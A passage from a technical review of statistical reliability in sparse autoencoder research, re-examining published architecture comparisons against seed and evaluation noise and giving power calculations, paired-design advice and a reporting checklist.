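Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compared six methods on seven datasets. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six strengths of each method's main penalty and 50 seeds for each strength. On average, the choice of method explained about 37% of the variance in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, leaving 41% to the seed. The seed could make a run with a poor setting score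 higher than one with a good setting. These percentages depend on the settings tested, since a wider range of penalty strengths would have explained more of the variance.

The same paper proved that unlabeled data can't determine the true properties without further assumptions, because infinitely many representations that mix the properties fit the data equally well. SAEs have a similar problem when several bases span the same plane, although sparsity is a further assumption that can sometimes single out one dictionary.

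Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2020) later found, in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, that a small number of labelled examples was often enough to choose a good model. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2020) chose models without labels. They trained each setting with several seeds and preferred settings whose runs learned similar representations. Song and colleagues used much the same principle when they chose SAE settings by PW-MCC.

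## Whether published gaps between architectures exceed the noise

Researchers usually train a new SAE design once at each setting, score it once and compare it with older designs that were also trained and scored once. Evaluation noise alone would rarely make two single scores differ by more than the minimum reliable differences from Chanin's rescoring experiment, so those differences can be used to check published comparisons.

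A gap below the minimum gives little reason to prefer either SAE. A gap above it suggests that the two SAEs differ on that metric, but the cause could still be the training seed rather than the architecture, so showing a difference between architectures may require a larger gap. For SCR at $N=20$, the standard deviation on the 65k Gemma Scope SAE is 0.008, which gives a minimum of 0.031. If training seeds moved the score twice as much as evaluation seeds do, accounting for both would multiply the minimum by $\sqrt{1+2^2} = 2.2$, to 0.070. The true factor is unknown because Chanin reports training-seed noise only as a share of the total variance.

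### Carrying a threshold to another SAE

Chanin treats the published thresholds as a rule of thumb and recommends recalculating them from an SAE's own standard deviation when precision matters. How well a threshold applies to another SAE depends on where the noise comes from. Much of the noise in an accuracy score comes from the sample of test examples and varies little between SAEs. With 1,000 examples, the standard error is 0.014 at an accuracy of 0.72 and 0.011 at 0.85. A cautious user can take the largest standard deviation among Chanin's four public SAEs, which gives thresholds of 0.012 for sae-probes at $k=5$ and 0.016 for both sparse probing at $k=5$ and autointerp.

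SCR and TPP delete particular latents, so their noise depends more on the dictionary. For SCR at $N=500$, the minimum ranges from 0.028 on the Llama SAE to 0.236 on the GPT-2 SAE, so it would be unsafe to use one dictionary's threshold for another.

A threshold also applies only to the configuration that produced it. When Chanin ran SCR on one dataset instead of two, the standard deviation at $N=10$ for the 16k SAE rose from 0.009 to 0.025, although the 0.025 comes from only three runs.

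### Eight published comparisons

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained five Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, one at each L0 of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, and compared them with the SAEBench baselines. Karvonen and colleagues don't mention repeated seeds for those baselines. Seven architectures, three widths, six L0 targets and two language models make 252 combinations, and they released "over 200" SAEs, so they can't have trained most combinations more than once.

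The table lists the two designs in each comparison with their scores in the same order. "Minimum" is the minimum reliable difference.

| Comparison | Metric | Scores | Training runs | Error bars | Minimum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka / BatchTopK, L0 of 40 (Bussmann and colleagues) | Absorption rate, lower is better | 0.05 / 0.49 | 1 | None | Not measured | Almost certainly exceeds it |
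| The same SAEs | Explained variance | 0.70 / 0.72 | 1 | None | Not measured | Cannot be told |
| Matryoshka / other designs (Karvonen and colleagues) | SCR, $N=20$ | 30–40% higher | 1 | None | 0.031 to 0.043 | Probably exceeds it |
| TopK / JumpReLU (Karvonen and colleagues) | Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | TopK ahead, shown as a graph | 1 | None | Not measured | Cannot be told |
| Aligned / standard training (Brzozowski and Chung) | SCR on Gemma-2-2B | Order changes near an L0 of 110 | Not stated | None | Depends on $N$ | Cannot be told |
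| P-annealing with / without aligned training (Brzozowski and Chung) | Share of latents alive | Nearly 1 / 0.73 | Not stated | None | Not measured | Almost certainly exceeds it |
| L2 weight penalty / none (*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*) | Steering success | 13.0% / 6.3% | 1 | Significance test | 3 to 6 points | Exceeds it for latents with a valid description |
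| Fully trained / partly random SAE (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) | Sparse probing | 0.72 / 0.69 | 3 at an L0 of 160 | Standard deviation | 0.035, or 0.020 for averages of three | Cannot be told |

The absorption gap is the easiest to accept. Chanin didn't rescore absorption, but a minimum of 0.44 would require a standard deviation of 0.11, and the largest Chanin found for any metric on any SAE was 0.060. The Matryoshka SAE also needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK.

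For SCR, Karvonen and colleagues report only the margin of 30–40%. If that is a relative difference and the runner-up scored 0.263, as the 65k Gemma Scope SAE did at the same $N$, the gap would be at least 0.079. That would clearly exceed the minimum for evaluation noise, but only just exceed the minimum of 0.070 that applies if training seeds matter twice as much as evaluation seeds.

The gap in explained variance between Matryoshka and BatchTopK is only 0.02. Chanin didn't measure evaluation noise for reconstruction, so there is no threshold for judging this gap. But explained variance varied very little between training seeds in Chanin's panel of Matryoshka variants, so the gap is probably real.

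The difference between TopK and JumpReLU is probably even smaller. In the GPT-2 results of Gerasimov and colleagues, TopK at an L0 of 64 led JumpReLU at an L0 of 58 by 0.008 in explained variance. Interpolating the TopK results to an L0 of 58 removes about half of this gap, so comparing the two designs at loosely matched sparsity could easily misstate the difference between them.

Aligned training, which ties each latent's encoder row to its decoder direction, improved SCR at all sparsity levels on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training was slightly ahead up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned training led by a growing margin above that. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the SAE has to be more selective. But an SAE is less selective at higher L0, because more latents are active, so the Gemma-2-2B results contradict their explanation. Without repeated seeds,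 standard training's small lead at low L0 could be noise. Aligned training had a far larger effect on dead latents. About 27% were dead with P-annealing alone, and almost none were dead when it was combined with aligned training.

The steering result for the L2 weight penalty has a $p$-value below 0.0001, but the test treats all attempts as independent. The experiment added each latent's direction to the activations on three prompts, and a language model judged whether the text had changed towards the latent's described concept. The ordinary SAE had 57 successes in 900 attempts, and the penalised one had 72 in 555. If the three attempts with each latent always succeeded or failed together, the effective sample sizes would be 300 and 185, and the $p$-value would rise to about 0.01.

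A bigger problem is that the 555 attempts leave out the 115 penalised latents that didn't get a valid description. Counting those latents as failures gives 72 successes in 900 attempts, or 8.0%, which is no longer significantly different from 6.3% ($p \approx 0.17$, even if all attempts are independent). That may be too strict, since a latent can steer text without having a good description, but it shows that the benefit depends on discarding over a third of the sampled latents. The test also compares only one SAE of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the training seed.

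The same paper reports that SAEs with a weight penalty are often among the best configurations on the SAEBench metrics. Five of the six penalty strengths tested were above zero, so even if the penalty had no effect, about five in six of the best configurations would have one.

### Four clearly different SAEs

Architectures usually differ more than the small variants of one design that Chanin trained with several seeds. For the larger differences, Chanin used the four SAEs described in the last section, BatchTopK and Matryoshka at a $k$ of 50 and 100, each trained once on 1.5 billion tokens. A signal-to-noise ratio compares the spread between the SAEs with the jitter within each training run:

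$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the four SAEs' average scores}}{\text{standard deviation of a run's scores around its own smooth trend}} .$$

The averages leave out the first 100 million tokens. Removing a fitted quadratic trend keeps steady improvement during training from counting as noise.

Each SAE was trained with only one seed, so the numerator includes seed variation. The Matryoshka seed panel gives a rough idea of how much. If four runs of one design differed only in their seed, the ratio would be about the square root of the seed share divided by the snapshot share. The last column below gives this figure, which is not Chanin's own and is somewhat too low because the snapshot share still contains the trend.

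| Metric | SNR for the four SAEs | Ratio from seeds alone |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 14.2 | below 0.1 |
| KL divergence | 10.4 | 0.2 |
| sae-probes, $k$ from 1 to 16 | 5.4 to 6.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| SCR, $N=20$ | 3.5 to 3.9 | 2.0 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Autointerp | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 1.1 to 1.6 | 0.4 |
| RAVEL cause | 1.0 | 0.5 |

For squared error and sae-probes, the four SAEs differ far more than seeds alone would explain. The evidence is weaker for SCR at $N=20$, where the ratio is less than twice the one from seeds alone. If snapshot jitter is similar in the two panels, four equally good designs would show a spread this large 5% to 10% of the time. Chanin regards a ratio of 2 or more as a comfortably stable signal, but for SCR, seeds alone could produce a ratio that high.

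Chanin is too pessimistic about the metrics at the bottom of the table. With a ratio of 2 or less, Chanin writes, picking a winner from one checkpoint is roughly a coin flip. If scores and noise are both normally distributed, the chance that one checkpoint from each of two SAEs ranks them correctly is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(\text{SNR})}{\pi} ,$$

which is 75% for a ratio of 1 and 84% for autointerp's 1.8. That is better than a coin flip, but still an error in about one of six autointerp comparisons, and "correctly" here only refers to these particular runs.

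Metrics agree better on these SAEs than on the similar variants (0.44 against 0.08), but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. The 0.44 is an average over 30 metrics with a ratio of at least 1, and many of these are the same metric at different settings, which would tend to agree anyway.

### Random and damaged dictionaries

A gap can exceed the noise and still be too small to matter. The SAE with random weights, used earlier to give a scale for autointerp, can also give one for the other metrics. The minimum in this table comes from the evaluation noise of the 16k Gemma Scope SAE, which is the trained counterpart of the random one.

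| Metric | Trained | Random | Difference | Minimum as a share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.858 | 0.744 | 0.114 | 14% |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.881 | 0.745 | 0.136 | 3% |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.694 | 0.096 | 12% |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 | 0.291 | 0.406 | 3% |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 | 0.210 | 17% |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 134% |

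(Chanin scored the trained and random SAEs with a reduced version of the benchmark, so the shares are approximate.)

For this SAE, a sparse probing score of 0.80 would be only halfway between the random and trained scores. The smallest reliable gap, 0.016, is a seventh of the improvement from training. For TPP at $N=10$, a single run can't reliably distinguish the trained SAE from the random one. Shuffling the decoder directions barely changes the sparse probing score (0.857 after shuffling), so a reliable gap on that metric is evidence about the encoder only.

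*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used baselines that are harder to beat because they train part of the SAE. One freezes the decoder at random directions and trains the encoder. Another freezes the encoder directions and trains the decoder and the activation thresholds. The third, called soft-frozen, lets decoder directions move but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The experiments used BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B.

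The baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs, with 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing with RAVEL. The main sweep used one seed, the same starting weights and the same data order throughout. The paper also reports standard deviations over three seeds at an L0 of 160 for every metric except autointerp.

It is hard to tell whether the small gaps are noise. The sparse probing scores appear to be for $k=1$, where a gap of 0.03 is too small to be reliable between two single runs but large enough between averages of three runs each. In causal editing, the baseline leads by 0.01. If the score is RAVEL's disentangle score, this lead exceeds the reliability threshold from the 65k Gemma Scope SAE (0.004) but not the one from the 16k SAE (0.012).

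The paper concludes that current metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The frozen baselines support this more directly than the soft-frozen one, which can still learn a good deal. If a latent starts with a cosine of $c$ to some useful direction, it can reach a cosine of

$$0.8\,c + 0.6\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

without breaking the constraint. Among 73,728 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the closest one to any given target has a cosine of about 0.10, so it can reach 0.68. That is just below the 0.7 that many papers accept as a match between two latents. The reconstruction score of 0.79, and probably the other headline scores, belong to this soft-frozen version, so they show that a rough approximation of the trained directions is enough for these metrics. They don't show that random directions are enough.

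Karvonen and colleagues tested another kind of random control by training SAEs on a Pythia-1B whose weights were still random. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR but only slightly better on autointerp. On TPP, the SAEs for the random model scored higher. Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading this as a failure of TPP, because TPP measures changes in classifiers that were already less accurate on the random model.

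### Whether a sweep can replace repeated training

A paper that trains each SAE once can still contain many comparisons. Karvonen and colleagues advise testing a design at several L0 values, partly to distinguish real improvements from statistical noise. Brzozowski and Chung report that aligned training improved reconstruction in two language models, at three widths and four sparsity penalties, which makes 24 comparisons. Such consistent improvement would seem extremely unlikely if aligned training had no effect.

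This is a good argument if the errors are independent. But if part of the error is common to all the comparisons, one lucky accident can produce every win. Suppose two designs are equally good and their gap at setting $j$ is $c - e_j$, where $c$ is common to all $n$ settings, $e_j$ is specific to one, and all have the same distribution. The gaps then have a correlation of 0.5. The first design wins everywhere exactly when $c$ is the largest of $n+1$ random draws, which has a probability of $1/(n+1)$. The second design can win everywhere in the same way, so the total probability is twice that:

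| Comparisons | One design wins all, independent errors | One design wins all, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 15 | 0.006% | 12.5% |
| 24 | 0.00001% | 8% |

The papers don't report the correlation, but shared seeds are a reason to expect one. A fixed evaluation seed tests every SAE on the same texts. If the runs also share a training seed, SAEs of equal width start from the same weights at every L0. Sharing seeds makes the comparison at each L0 fairer, because some of the luck affects both designs equally and cancels, but the remaining luck can recur at every L0.

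The eight SCR tasks remove only two unwanted concepts, gender in four tasks and sentiment in the other four. If one design's starting weights happen to give it a clean latent for gender, its score could rise on half of the tasks at several values of L0. Agreement across widths should be more informative than agreement across L0, because changing the width requires at least partly different starting weights. Testing another layer or language model changes the activations as well.

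By that standard, the evidence for Matryoshka is limited despite the number of SAEs. The SAEBench sweep covers many L0 values and three widths but only one layer in each of two language models, and the SCR advantage on Gemma-2-2B didn't appear on Pythia-160M. The two papers that report the advantage aren't independent replications, because Karvonen and Nanda worked on both, and Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench's baseline SAEs and metrics.

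A sweep does not protect against a systematic advantage in the pipeline, because an unfair training recipe can favour the same design at every setting. The earlier reversal of ReLU's absorption results after a change of recipe and metric shows that this is a practical concern. Bussmann and colleagues also chose fixed prefixes over random ones because the fixed ones scored slightly better in the evaluations, so the Matryoshka design benefited slightly from selection in a way the baselines may not have.

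An accident shared by the runs in one pipeline would have to be enormous to explain the difference between absorption rates of 0.05 and 0.49, so even one run per L0 is fairly strong evidence for that metric. A lead of 0.02 in sparse probing at $k=5$ is close to the minimum, and repeated wins of that size within one pipeline could easily share a cause.

Synthetic data offer a check from a different pipeline. Matryoshka SAEs did best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic model, which has built-in hierarchies. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead used 3,200 features that fire independently, some far more often than others. Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered only 7–9% of these features and TopK recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The two synthetic models also differ in other ways, including the number of dimensions, but the results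 are consistent with Matryoshka's advantage depending on hierarchy in the data. Running more seeds on Gemma-2-2B would make the advantage there more certain but wouldn't show whether it holds for concepts that don't form a hierarchy.

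## How to design and report a comparison that can be trusted

The number of SAEs to train for each architecture depends on how much scores vary between runs and on the smallest gap the comparison should be able to detect.

### Choosing the number of training seeds

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to turn these two targets into a number of seeds for reinforcement learning, where results vary a great deal between runs. It builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, in which Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm with ten seeds and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different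 algorithms. Every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

Using too few seeds can produce a significant difference where none exists. Colas and colleagues got one ($p = 0.031$) when they compared an algorithm with itself, using five seeds on each side. Too few seeds can also hide a difference. Two variants of the algorithm did not differ significantly with five seeds each ($p = 0.1$) but did with ten ($p = 0.004$). From the five-seed results, Colas and colleagues had calculated a 51% chance of missing a difference of the observed size with five seeds and a 19% chance with ten.

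For SAEs, suppose each architecture gets $n$ training runs and each SAE gets $m$ evaluations. The average score of one SAE then has variance

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{evaluation}}}{m} ,$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ covers everything that differs between finished runs, including the luck of the checkpoint. The difference between the two architectures' averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$, and it has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap $\Delta$ must be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

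$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times \sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} .$$

Chanin measured an evaluation spread of 0.009 for sparse probing at $k=1$ on the 65k Gemma Scope SAE. If we assume a training spread of 0.010, detecting a gap of 0.01 with one evaluation per SAE requires $15.7 \times (0.010^2 + 0.009^2)/0.01^2 = 28.4$ runs, which rounds up to 29 seeds for each architecture.

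The table shows the total GPU time for both architectures, in hours on an Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU. It uses Chanin's figures of about 3 hours to train an SAE on 300 million tokens and 12 hours for 1.5 billion. One run of sparse probing takes 20 to 40 minutes, counted here as half an hour.

| Evaluations per SAE | Seeds per architecture | Hours, 300 million tokens | Hours, 1.5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
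| 1 | 29 | 203 | 725 |
| 2 | 23 | 184 | 598 |
| 3 | 20 | 180 | 540 |
| 5 | 19 | 209 | 551 |
| Unlimited | 16 | – | – |

Repeated scoring can't replace repeated training. Even if evaluation noise disappeared completely, each architecture would still need 16 seeds. A few extra evaluations are worthwhile when they cost much less than training. If training one SAE costs $c_{\text{train}}$ and one evaluation costs $c_{\text{evaluation}}$, the cheapest design has about

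$$m = \frac{\sigma_{\text{evaluation}}}{\sigma_{\text{train}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{evaluation}}}}$$

evaluations per SAE, which is 2.2 for the shorter runs and 4.4 for the longer ones.

The size of the gap matters far more than the number of evaluations, because halving the gap quadruples the number of seeds needed. With one evaluation per SAE, a gap of 0.03 requires 4 seeds per architecture and a gap of 0.005 requires 114. These numbers are slightly too low because the formula treats the variances as known. Estimating the variances from the runs adds about one seed per architecture.

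A pilot study can replace the assumed training spread with a measured one, but a small pilot can be badly wrong. In an example by Colas and colleagues, an unlucky pilot of five runs leads the experimenter to choose 7 seeds when the comparison needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs per algorithm and more seeds in the main experiment than the formula gives. Twenty short runs of two SAE architectures would take about 120 hours to train, more than half the training time of the main experiment. Pooling the spread over several designs takes less time. With the 12 runs in Chanin's Matryoshka panel, the true standard deviation could be about 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate. Since $n$ depends on the variance, the number of seeds could still be too low by a factor of almost four.

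Running too few seeds also distorts the results that do reach significance. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that underpowered experiments are widespread in language processing and warned that their significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect or even reverse its sign. In the worked example, with three seeds per architecture, a measured gap would be significant only if it reached about 0.03, three times the true gap.

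With enough seeds, any real difference becomes statistically significant, even one too small to matter. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) therefore also requires the better method to win at least 75% of the time when one run of each method is drawn at random. In the example above, the better method would win only about 70% of the time, so even a well-established gap of 0.01 would fall short. In the paper's simulations, comparing single runs and accepting any gap at least as large as a typical published improvement missed about 75% of the differences that met this standard. The paper's own test, with 50 runs per method, missed about 30%.

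### What the runs should share

If two architectures train on the same activations in the same order, and the metric tests both on the same examples, some of their luck cancels in the difference. A paired design repeats this with a new data order and new examples for each pair and analyses the $n$ differences. If the two scores in a pair have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of pairs is

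$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\Delta^2} .$$

A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number of seeds in the example from 29 to 15. Without any correlation, pairing doesn't reduce the number of seeds and makes the test slightly less sensitive. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running a pilot of about ten seeds and measuring the spread of the paired differences, which avoids guessing $\rho$.

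The pairs must differ from one another, however. With the SAEBench defaults they would all use the same evaluation seed, and adding pairs would not average out that shared luck. Bouthillier and colleagues give the general formula. When $k$ runs share some source of luck, so that their scores have an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2 ,$$

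and the second term doesn't shrink towards zero as $k$ grows. They tested this on five tasks, including image classification and sentiment analysis. When only the initial weights changed between runs, up to 100 runs were worth no more than about two fully independent ones. Changing the data split, data order and other random choices as well cost nothing extra and raised this to between 2 and 100, depending on the task. The numbers may be different for SAEs, which train on hundreds of millions of tokens, but many SAE studies also change only the initial weights.

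Pairing on data order can also save compute. A language model has to process the training text to produce activations, and one stream of activations could train an SAE of each architecture at once. Chanin's SAEs for synthetic data each trained in 20 to 30 minutes, which Chanin attributes to the absence of a language model, although the SAEs were also smaller. Training all the seeds of one architecture on a single stream would use even less compute, but the seeds would then share one data order.

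*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) shows that training many replicates is feasible when SAEs are small. The study fixed its definitions of success in advance and trained 20 SAEs in each of ten settings, on synthetic data with 64 dimensions and 256 true features. The 20 SAEs in a setting trained together in one program, which took 10 to 18 hours on a consumer graphics card. They differed only in their initial weights, so the variation among their results excludes any effect of the data. None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the true features. But 20 seeds are too few to measure rare outcomes reliably, since even 20 failures out of 20 in one setting are compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

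### What counts as one observation

In a comparison of architectures, the training run is the unit of replication. An SAE with 32,768 latents, scores on 35 probing tasks and nine saved checkpoints is still only one sample of what its architecture produces.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) proposed stratified bootstrap confidence intervals for averages over many tasks. The method draws runs at random with replacement, separately for each task, recomputes the average, and repeats this many times to see how much the average varies. Drawing runs separately for each task works if each task has its own training runs. But one SAE provides scores for all 35 probing tasks, and an SAE that turned out well by chance may score higher on many of them at once. The resampling therefore has to keep all of an SAE's scores together, or the interval will be too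 narrow.

Bootstrapping also works poorly with few runs. Three runs allow only ten distinct resamples, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* notes that its bootstrap intervals are too narrow with so few runs. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs and prefer Welch's $t$-test, which allows the two methods to have different variances. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default and the $t$ distribution where the data fit its assumptions. With the three to ten seeds feasible for most SAE studies, the $t$-test is the safer choice, although its error rate in Colas and colleagues' data was slightly above the nominal 5%.

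Checkpoints can't replace training runs, but averaging over them reduces snapshot noise. A simple way to reduce evaluation noise at the same time is to score each of the last $m$ checkpoints once, with a different evaluation seed for each. If checkpoint effects are independent and have no trend, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{snapshot}} + \sigma^2_{\text{evaluation}}}{m} .$$

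Averaging scores over $m$ late checkpoints takes as much compute as scoring the final checkpoint $m$ times, which would reduce only the variability that comes from evaluation. The experimenter should choose the checkpoints before seeing any scores and take them at the same token counts for every architecture. The average describes the last part of training, but most users will download only the final checkpoint, so its score is worth reporting separately.

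### Equal tuning budgets

A fair comparison gives every architecture the same number of tuning trials and the same rule for picking the best setting, then retrains each architecture at its chosen setting with new seeds. Ideally, researchers would repeat the hyperparameter search for every run, because its outcome also depends on chance. Bouthillier and colleagues found that repeating the search changed scores about as much, on average, as changing the initial weights.

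With ten trials per search and 19 runs, the ideal design requires training about 190 SAEs per architecture, while a single search followed by 19 runs requires 29. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, 100 runs took 1,070 hours with a new search for each run and 21 hours with one shared search. But with a shared search, a lucky or unlucky choice of hyperparameters affects every run. If this produced a correlation of only 0.1 between runs, the 19 runs would be worth about 7 independent ones by the formula above. Running two or three independent searches per architecture, and dividing the seeds among them, would at least show whether the results depend on the search.

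### Ranks and many metrics

A ranking can look precise even when several positions are uncertain. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) reports how often each algorithm takes each rank over 200,000 bootstrap samples. Suppose three SAE architectures have mean scores of 0.865, 0.852 and 0.851 over ten seeds each, and each mean has a standard error of 0.003. The top architecture would come first in over 99% of the samples, but the second would beat the third in only about 59%, so the ranking should show one winner and a tie for second place.

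With few seeds, pairwise tests can give similar rank intervals. An architecture's best possible rank is one plus the number of architectures significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of architectures minus the number significantly worse than it. The tests need a correction for multiple comparisons, because seven architectures make 21 pairs.

Testing many metrics creates the same problem. If two architectures were equally good and 34 metrics varied independently, the chance of at least one significant difference would be $1 - 0.95^{34}$, or 83%. The Bonferroni correction brings this below 5%, but it would raise the 29 seeds in the example to 59. A less strict method, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions for large sets of related tests, controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are false. It sorts the $M$ $p$-values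 from smallest to largest, finds the last one for which

$$p_{(i)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{i}{M} ,$$

and accepts that result and all those before it.

The easiest solution is to choose one main metric, including its $k$ or $N$, before training and to treat the others as exploratory. This also prevents researchers from searching for a setting where the new design wins.

### When only one large run is affordable

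Many teams can't train even three copies of their largest SAE, but they can estimate the noise on smaller ones. Twelve short runs, three for each of four architectures, would take about 36 hours to train. If they gave the spreads assumed above, a single run's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.0135, and the minimum reliable difference between two single runs would be

$$2.306 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.0135 \approx 0.044 ,$$

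where 2.306 comes from the $t$ distribution with eight degrees of freedom. The researcher would report smaller gaps between the large SAEs as ties. This assumes that the noise is similar at both sizes, which may not be true, since wider dictionaries usually share fewer latents between runs. Repeating the small experiment at a second size would show whether the spread is growing.

The claim should also match the evidence. One training run of each design can show that a particular SAE scores higher than another, which may be all a user choosing between two downloads needs, but it can't show that the same design would win after retraining.

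Sometimes a study has enough compute for more seeds but uses it for something else. Chanin trained the four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens with one seed each because more seeds would have taken too much compute. Two more seeds would have taken about 96 hours of training and perhaps another 16 hours of evaluation if only the final checkpoints were scored. Scoring all the study's checkpoints took far longer, 500 to 650 hours. This showed how scores change during training, but extra seeds would have been more useful for ranking architectures.

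### What researchers recommend

Song and colleagues recommend reporting the consistency of latents between runs, measured by PW-MCC, alongside reconstruction and sparsity in papers that present new architectures, benchmarks or SAEs for others to reuse. Measuring consistency requires at least two runs of the same design, so a study that already uses several seeds needs little extra computation. Matching two dictionaries with 65,536 latents took them a few hours on an ordinary processor. For a one-off application, they think longer training or a wider search may be a better use of resources, but they would list the missing consistency score as a limitation.

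*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also recommends comparing every stability score with the score of random dictionaries, and reporting several checks together: reconstruction, decoder matching, agreement between activations on new data, and a test against known features or a downstream task. Quality scores also need a random baseline.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose checking the stability of autointerp scores by repeating the evaluation with different random draws of example passages. A metric passes if its intraclass correlation (ICC) is at least 0.5 and the top-scoring latents overlap between draws at least twice as much as expected by chance. None of their four metrics reaches an ICC of 0.5 across draws on either model, so even detection, which they consider the most stable, fails the check they recommend as the default. The check is useful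 for selecting individual latents but too strict for ranking architectures, whose average scores are much steadier.

Their reporting checklist is easier to adopt. It includes the corpus, the passage sampling method, the number of draws, the model that writes the descriptions and at least one measure of stability. It should also list the scoring model and the prompts. Reporting these details doesn't make scores from different papers comparable, so a new paper still has to rescore the older SAEs with its own pipeline.

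Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, along with RAVEL's cause and isolation scores. The evidence reported earlier against TPP at its usual setting is strong, but the evidence against SCR at small $N$ is more mixed. RAVEL is available only for Gemma-2-2B, so on any other model, dropping both SCR and TPP would leave reconstruction as the only metric on Chanin's list that tests the decoder. Until a better test of interventions exists, it may be reasonable to keep SCR as a secondary result, reported at several values of $N$ and never used alone to pick a winner.

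Chanin also recommends using more, and more varied, datasets per metric. In the worked example, this would save a lot of compute. The evaluation spread of sae-probes at $k=1$ was only 0.001 on the same SAE, so if the training spread stayed at 0.010, 16 seeds with one evaluation each would be enough.

### Objections

Testing for small differences between architectures takes a lot of compute. Even the least demanding experiment in the table takes 180 hours to test a gap of 0.01, and nobody will train 20 copies of a very large SAE. Large differences, such as Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on absorption, need only a few seeds. When two architectures differ by less than 0.01, a user can often pick the one that is faster to train. A small team can also save compute by testing fewer variants, because it learns more about which is better from training two variants ten times each than from training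 20 variants once.

It is less clear that consistency should be a goal. Song and colleagues mention the sceptical view that an SAE offers a pragmatic decomposition of a model's activations rather than a universal set of features. If so, two runs could find different but equally useful latents, and their disagreement would not be a fault. A high consistency score also doesn't guarantee quality. An SAE with its decoder frozen at the same random directions in every run would have a PW-MCC of 1 without learning any directions. Rewarding consistency could also lead designers to discard rare but meaningful latents that only some runs find. Song and colleagues also say that consistent latents can still have plausible but wrong explanations.

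These are good reasons not to rank architectures by consistency alone, but consistency is still worth reporting. Someone who labels the latents of a public SAE, or builds a monitoring tool on a few of them, needs to know whether retraining would produce the same latents. Even someone who cares only about practical performance needs to know how much benchmark scores vary between seeds, because an apparent improvement may just be a lucky run.

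### A reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether it concerns two particular SAEs or two architectures, and on which models and layers |
| Main metric | The metric and its settings, chosen before training, and the smallest gap that would matter |
| Training runs | The number per architecture, the reason for that number, and any failed or excluded runs |
| Seeds | What each seed controls (initial weights, data order, evaluation sample) and what the runs share |
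| Matching | Measured L0, width, training tokens and the share of dead latents for every SAE |
| Tuning | The number of trials per architecture, the selection rule, and whether the final runs used new seeds |
| Checkpoints | Which ones count towards the score, and the final checkpoint's score |
| Evaluation | Repeats per SAE, datasets and software version; for autointerp also the corpus, sampling, draws, prompts and both language models |
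| Noise | Training-seed and evaluation spread separately, in score units |
| Result | The gap with a confidence interval based on training runs, and the score of every run |
| Ranking | Rank intervals, with ties shown as ties |
| Multiple tests | The number of metrics and pairs tested, and the correction used |
| Baselines | Scores of older designs under the same pipeline, and of a random or partly random SAE |
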